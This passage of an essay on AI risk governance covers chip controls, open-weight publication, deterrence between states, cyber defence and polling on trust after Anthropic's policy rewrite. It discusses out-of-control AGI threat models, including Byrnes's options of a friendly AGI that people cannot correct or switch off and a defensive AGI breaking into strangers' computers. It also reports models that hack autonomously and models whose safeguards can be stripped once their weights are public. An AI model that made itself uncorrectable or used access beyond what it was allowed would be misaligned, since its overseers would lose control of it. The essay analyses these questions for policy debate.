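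The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works. It is also unclear how well the earlier controls worked. Chinese developers have had about a tenth of the computing power, yet they still publish models only three months behind the best closed ones. The controls may have achieved little, or they may have kept China from overtaking the United States.

The rule has a more basic weakness against malicious builders, because it sorts customers by nationality rather than intent. It would not stop a doomsday cult in Lisbon from renting chips. Guest and colleagues come closer to what is needed by suggesting that governments require a licence to develop powerful AI or use very large clusters of chips, and deny it to people likely to be malicious. But officials would have to recognise such people in time. Japan granted Aum Shinrikyo legal status as a religious organisation in 1989, six years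 before its subway attack.

No limit on chips does much about someone who adapts an existing model, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power.

### Restrictions on publishing weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. AISI describes publishing the weights of a highly capable hacking model as a "persistent and irreversible" risk. Developers could avoid this risk by keeping the weights of their most dangerous models private and letting people use the models through a website, as most leading companies do.

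GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example of the risk. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks largely on its own and that Zhipu released it without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making open releases look reckless. But Epoch AI, the research group behind Mantell and Stewart's figures, ranked GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the model too.

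Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A purely American ban would have done little to stop malicious people. In December the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one, so an attacker who lost access to every American open model would still have had the best one. Only an agreement that included China could restrict access to both countries' models.

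A broad restriction would also hinder useful work. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. None of these models could help anyone attack a power station. A rule that covered only models above a threshold of dangerous capability would exempt them, provided that regulators could measure the capability before release.

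### Deterrence between states

Chip limits and publication rules do little to restrain a state that has its own chips and keeps its research secret. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain such a state. They argue that a major power would, if it could, stop a rival from gaining overwhelming superiority through AI or risking loss of control of it. Rivals could start by spying and covertly interfering with the state's training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on its data centres or the power stations that supply them, and finally to bombing. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

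Sabotage of this kind has partly worked before. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran replaced the machines and the programme continued. An AI project might recover faster, because its staff could restart training from a saved copy of the model.

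Deterrence also requires states to see what their rivals are doing. Spies can find a large data centre but may not know what is running inside it or how close the model is to a dangerous threshold. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether this period of uncertainty before the most advanced AI arrives is more dangerous than the race itself. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, but acting on suspicion could lead it to bomb a harmless laboratory and start a war.

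The threat of retaliation does little to deter someone who wants the world to end or whom nobody can find. To stop terrorists, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to track AI chips and secure model weights rather than rely on deterrence, though both measures have weak points.

### Stronger public defences

Fixing a hospital's software makes the hospital safer from criminals, foreign spies and a careless company's runaway AI, and defenders don't need to know who will attack. Portable pumps gave nuclear plants the same advantage after Fukushima. In biology, better ventilation and stocks of good masks would also slow any airborne disease, whoever made it.

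AI has already sped up this work. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The head of the NCSC said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system most servers use, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

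AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and defenders had only about four months before Zhipu released, in August, GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at hacking.

Attackers can still exploit a flaw after the software maker publishes a fix, because they can study the fix before most users have received the update. In controlled tests, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that an open-weight model can take advantage of this delay cheaply. Software makers could shorten the delay, but many organisations are slow to install available updates. The NCSC found that good practice would have prevented nearly all recent attacks, which suggests that the practice works but too few organisations follow it.

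### Safe AI against unsafe AI

Careful developers who hope to protect everyone else with their own AI could fail even if researchers solve alignment, according to Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*. Suppose careful people already have powerful, well-behaved AGI, and then somebody less careful builds one that escapes control. Byrnes sees four obstacles to the good AGI stopping the bad one:

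1. Attack may be easier than defence. A hostile AGI might need to start only one nuclear war, while defenders have to prevent every attempt.
2. People may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it act. For example, it might find the other AGI faster by breaking into strangers' computers, which its owners would probably forbid.
3. Defence on this scale needs a great deal of money and equipment, and the good AGI may not get enough.
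4. Once a hostile AGI is running, it may be too late. Defenders might have to stop anyone from building one, which is a much more aggressive task than guarding against attacks.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would overcome these obstacles. He considers three extreme options more likely to work: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, handing the defence to a friendly AGI that people can't correct or switch off, or building an enormous defence system after a first catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to take any of these options, and that mistakes in carrying them out could be disastrous. An AGI that people can't switch off would also lack the protection at the centre of Russell's design.

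Byrnes mainly worries about AGI that nobody controls. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* extends the worry to malicious people whose AGI obeys them. It predicts that the first AGI systems will follow orders and that their owners will hesitate to use them to stop everyone else from building AGI. As AGI spreads, it argues, someone will eventually order theirs to prepare an attack in secret. The winner will tend to be the worst person who has an AGI, because whoever attacks first probably wins and decent people are slower to risk mass destruction.

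One reader objected that this argument undermines itself. If striking first is so effective, the careful people who get AGI first could use the same advantage to prevent dangerous projects. If they can't prevent new projects, an attacker couldn't either, and his victory wouldn't last. The post's author agreed that the same abilities would serve both purposes, but said that preventing other projects might be bloody, so careful people might put it off until somebody worse acts.

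The answer is plausible, but it implies that careful people would fail because they lacked permission or resolve, not because their AI was too weak. Another reader argued that an AGI that blocks dangerous projects would be a good defence if the public supported it, but would end up fighting the public if not. Byrnes's second obstacle is therefore partly political, and governments could reduce it by deciding in advance what a defensive AI may do and who may order it to act.

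The post also treats Byrnes's own scenario as less likely, because its author expects AI to mostly follow instructions and the first people to control AGI to avoid apocalyptic attacks. It offers nuclear weapons as a hopeful comparison, since the world has so far survived their spread to several countries. But only nine countries have them. The author thinks a handful of governments with AGI might coexist for a while, and hopes they would agree to stop its spread and share the benefits.

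The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Defenders found thousands of flaws with AI before attackers had a comparable model, so a lead helps somewhat. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because AI systems that defend networks on their own are not yet reliable. Current AI is much weaker than the AI Byrnes has in mind. His argument gives good reason not to rely on safe AI as the only defence, but it doesn't show that such a defence would fail, particularly if the careful developers are well ahead and have permission to act.

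### Who is beyond control, and whose control

| Malicious builder | What an AI developer can do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who has already downloaded a dangerous model | Nothing about the copy; help defenders | Limit the damage and punish attacks |
| Someone waiting for the next open-weight model | Keep its own model private | Governments can agree on limits to publication |
| A thief | Protect its weights | Governments can help it resist other states |
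| A private group that wants to train its own model | Very little | Governments can restrict and monitor large supplies of chips |
| A leading state with its own chips | Very little | Other states can deter it or negotiate, without certainty of success |

Only the first and last rows describe people who are almost impossible to stop. Nobody can recall a file from thousands of computers, and no outside authority can reliably keep a major power from training whatever it likes on its own territory. Even in these cases, defenders can make an attack less damaging, and a state's leaders usually want to survive, which gives others some leverage over them.

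No single developer can control the rest, but a government, or several acting together, could. A company that calls malicious builders uncontrollable could more accurately write that it cannot stop a private group from training a dangerous model, but that a licensing authority could.

That authority might not stay effective for long. If the computing power needed to match a given model keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of 64 in four years. A project that needs 100,000 of today's chips would then need about 1,600, and inspectors might never notice a data centre that small.

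## Public trust in AI safety plans that admit gaps

No single company can act against most malicious AI builders, but governments can, and they are more likely to do so if voters want them to. American polls suggest that voters want the government to act. The polls also show that few people trust the leaders of AI companies, but they don't measure whether admitting gaps in safety plans affects that trust.

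### Whom people trust and what they fear

Two surveys provide a baseline from before the events of 2026. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 asked about confidence in AI companies, and Gallup asked that spring whether people would accept slower progress in return for safety rules. The most detailed recent figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press helps to run.

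| Poll of US adults | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024, 5,410 people | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Gallup, spring 2025, about 3,100 people | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% chose rules, 9% speed |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% had little or none, 24% had some or a lot |
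| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Which is more worrying: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so | 52% said humans, 33% AI agents |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% in favour, 9% against |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% said too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

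Pew and Quinnipiac asked different questions, so the gap between 59% and 74% doesn't prove that trust fell. Neither question separates honesty from competence, so someone who thinks AI executives are sincere but incompetent might give the same answer as someone who thinks they are lying. YouGov's November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), has the same problem.

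The answers about humans and AI agents are also hard to apply to malicious builders, because a respondent who fears "humans using AI" could be thinking of a fraudster with a chatbot, a foreign army, a terrorist who trains his own model, or the AI companies themselves. Companies' plans cover the fraudster but mostly leave out the terrorist. Still, the poll shows that most people worry more about humans using AI than about AI acting on its own, so an alignment plan aimed only at the latter would miss their greater concern.

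Support for AI regulation is broad, but in Pew's survey, 62% had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. A company that admits a gap and says government should fill it is therefore pointing to another institution that most Americans distrust on AI.

None of these results comes from a question about a plan that admits it cannot stop some threat. A pollster could easily ask, "An AI company says it can make its own AI safe but cannot stop someone else from deliberately building a dangerous one. Does this make you trust the company more, less, or neither?" But people are not very good at predicting what would change their minds, so the answers would be weaker evidence than an experiment.

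### How people received Anthropic's rewrite

Reactions to real admissions give some idea of what a poll might find. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, made the most careful case for the change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that they disliked the rewrite at first and came to see it more favourably. In their view Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its own standards in time:

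1. It could pause and fall behind its rivals.
2. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception for reckless rivals, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.
3. It could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks.

They prefer the third, because it is "better to be honest about constraints" than to retain promises that nobody will carry out. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged candour, because admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger a pause.

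Chris Painter, who directs METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, liked Anthropic's new emphasis on reporting risks openly, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. But he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Others called the rewrite a broken promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules, but argues that it should still face consequences. He writes that people had relied on those rules, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. Among the reactions he collects, the physicist Max Tegmark summed up Anthropic's position as a promise in 2024 and "Nvm" (never mind) in 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said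 that he had never believed the policy and that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had always gone back on promises to do something safe and expensive later. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for his company DeepMind and chose Google, which had promised an ethics board.

People disagree about how firm the promise had been. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to the post that Anthropic employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times. He recalled that some had said they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't. For anyone who believed them,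 the rewrite brought back a threat they thought Anthropic had promised to deal with.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, asked what Anthropic had gained from that impression. He suggested that its staff had used the promises to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the promises had helped somewhat with recruitment. He disputed the claim about voluntary measures, saying the company had hoped that governments would turn such promises into law. But he agreed that Anthropic and many of its employees, himself included, had shown "pretty poor judgement" in making the early policy sound much more binding than it was.

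This is a more serious complaint than embarrassment over a changed plan. If a council promises to build a flood wall and then admits that it won't, the residents who bought houses because of the promise are worse off than if the council had never made it. The admission still helps people who haven't bought yet.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they were punishing OpenAI, which the reader thought took safety less seriously. That would be a bad incentive, because the easiest way for a company to avoid breaking a promise is never to make one. Excusing broken promises would be no better, because nobody would have reason to believe the next one. Mowshowitz advises companies to say from the start when a promise depends on what others do, which avoids both problems. Anthropic had put its exception for reckless rivals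 in a footnote.

### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. According to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Neither company immediately commented, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

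Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. Coxon denied that this was a marketing stunt, and he had little to gain from one. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

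Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) sees this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone believes in the danger but doesn't believe they can stop alone.

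On 3 October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, announced in *The Atlantic* that he too had resigned. He had worked on the reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026) and thought that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

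*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants. The contrast between the two industries is a little too neat, because nuclear regulators also learned from failures, notably Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But a reactor's owner has to convince a regulator before switching it on, and no American AI company needs a comparable licence.

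On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some of her sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

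OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, enough to show that the doubts exist but not how common they are among thousands of employees. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do.

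All of these warnings concern the companies' own AI. Hubinger conceded that Anthropic's methods may not work for Anthropic itself, rather than that malicious people might ignore them. Unlike an exclusion such as Tor's, which leaves the rest of the protection intact, this gap is in the part of the plan that the company claims to cover.

### Three ways to lose trust

People who say they have lost trust in a company may mean that it admitted it cannot do something, that it weakened an earlier promise, or that it keeps building despite the danger. Habryka judged these differently. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, which he considered unworkable, but that it should be held accountable for breaking its word. He also thought it should stop building more capable AI and campaign for a pause.

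| | Admitting the limit | Weakening the promise | Continuing to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Freund | Approve | Accept the reasons, but expect some loss of trust and fear that rivals will copy it | Accept the argument about rivals, but want a stronger push for regulation |
| Mowshowitz | Thanks Anthropic | Main complaint | Fears that rivals will become a universal excuse |
| Habryka | Approves | Wants Anthropic to answer for it | Wants it to stop |
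| Coxon | Not his subject | Not his subject | Main complaint |
| Robinson | Not his subject | Not his subject | Objects to the haste of OpenAI's launches |

None of these people holds the admission itself against the company, which fits the experiments in which admitting uncertainty did little harm, on average, to trust in the speaker. But they are specialists and insiders who read safety policies closely, and most of the public has probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who learned of it from a headline about a "weakened pledge" would hear about the admission and the broken promise together, and would find it hard to react to them separately.

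The polls cannot separate the causes either. Pew found low confidence in AI companies about a year and a half before the rewrite, so the rewrite did not create it. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Between the two polls, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, and Coxon had resigned. This suggests that general attitudes change slowly, but the question was about daily life, and trust may have changed differently.

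Many people also distrust AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety plans. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Anthropic published its rewrite during a dispute with the Pentagon, and Engadget linked the two in its headline. Some of the rewrite's harshest critics praised the company for standing up to the government. Any measure of trust in Anthropic that week would have combined reactions to the rewrite and to the dispute.

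Pollsters could do better by asking the same question before and after such an event, and asking people what they had heard about it. If trust fell only among those who knew about the rewrite, the rewrite would be a more likely cause, though people who follow AI news differ from those who don't.

### If somebody else can build it anyway

If a developer concedes that malicious people can build dangerous AI, people may ask what its alignment work is for. Few critics call the work pointless. The title of the forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* comes close, and Nielsen argues that alignment offers no lasting protection, though he denies that this means nobody should do it.

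In the debate over Anthropic's rewrite, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the plan cannot be to count on "good guys" to win the race. I. M. J. McInnis, replying to Karnofsky, mocked anyone who still thought that "A Good Guy With An AI could save us". Both attacked the idea that a well-meaning company will protect everyone else. That idea depends on what malicious and careless builders do, unlike the narrower claim that alignment research makes willing developers' own AI safer.

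The autumn's warnings strengthen the case for alignment research. Hubinger's estimate covers AI from every developer and doesn't separate accidents from malice, but he gave it while explaining that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. If a good part of the danger comes from companies that want safe AI and can't build it, alignment research is worthwhile. But the same warnings are also a reason to be less confident that the research will succeed in time.

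A developer addressing the public would still do well to begin with misuse, because more people fear it. If the developer discusses only AI that turns against its makers and then admits that its plan doesn't cover criminals, people could reasonably conclude that it has worked on the wrong problem.

### Bad actors as a reason to race

The opposite criticism is that companies overstate the threat from bad actors because it gives them a reason to keep building. Mowshowitz predicts that pointing to "the other guys" will become an almost universal excuse for going ahead, however risky it is. Lovely thinks a company that believes the race is better with it taking part "can never decide not to race". Coxon, who had worked at two of the companies, described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing on.

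The history of Anthropic's policy gives this criticism some support. Williams and Freund trace how its exception for reckless rivals widened from an emergency involving "a clearly bad actor" in 2023 to the normal rule, which makes stronger protections depend on what ordinary competitors do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training AI while its competitors went ahead. The AI researcher known as davidad went further and called racing the right move in 2026, for people's safety as well as for profit. Williams and Freund agree that rivals are a real problem. But they conclude that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

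Karnofsky replied that things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power. McInnis objected that such will does not come or go on its own, and that Anthropic's chief executive had helped to weaken it by dismissing a pause in his essays. The polls support McInnis in part. Well before the rewrite, Gallup had found large support for safety rules even if they slowed development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. The government was more of an obstacle than the public, because President Trump opposed a slowdown for fear of China.

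Hauser (2026) argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that people who really believe in a catastrophe should be willing to sacrifice some of their other preferences to prevent it, and he uses this standard to judge whether AI safety advocates are sincere. By that standard, a company that cites reckless rivals should support laws that would bind those rivals, even if doing so hurts its own interests. In November, Amodei proposed an American law that could block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. This partly meets the standard, though it came nine months after the rewrite.

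Mowshowitz set a stricter test in April, when he promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about the excuse if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant sacrifice to itself. The training delay Anthropic announced in November is probably too short to count.
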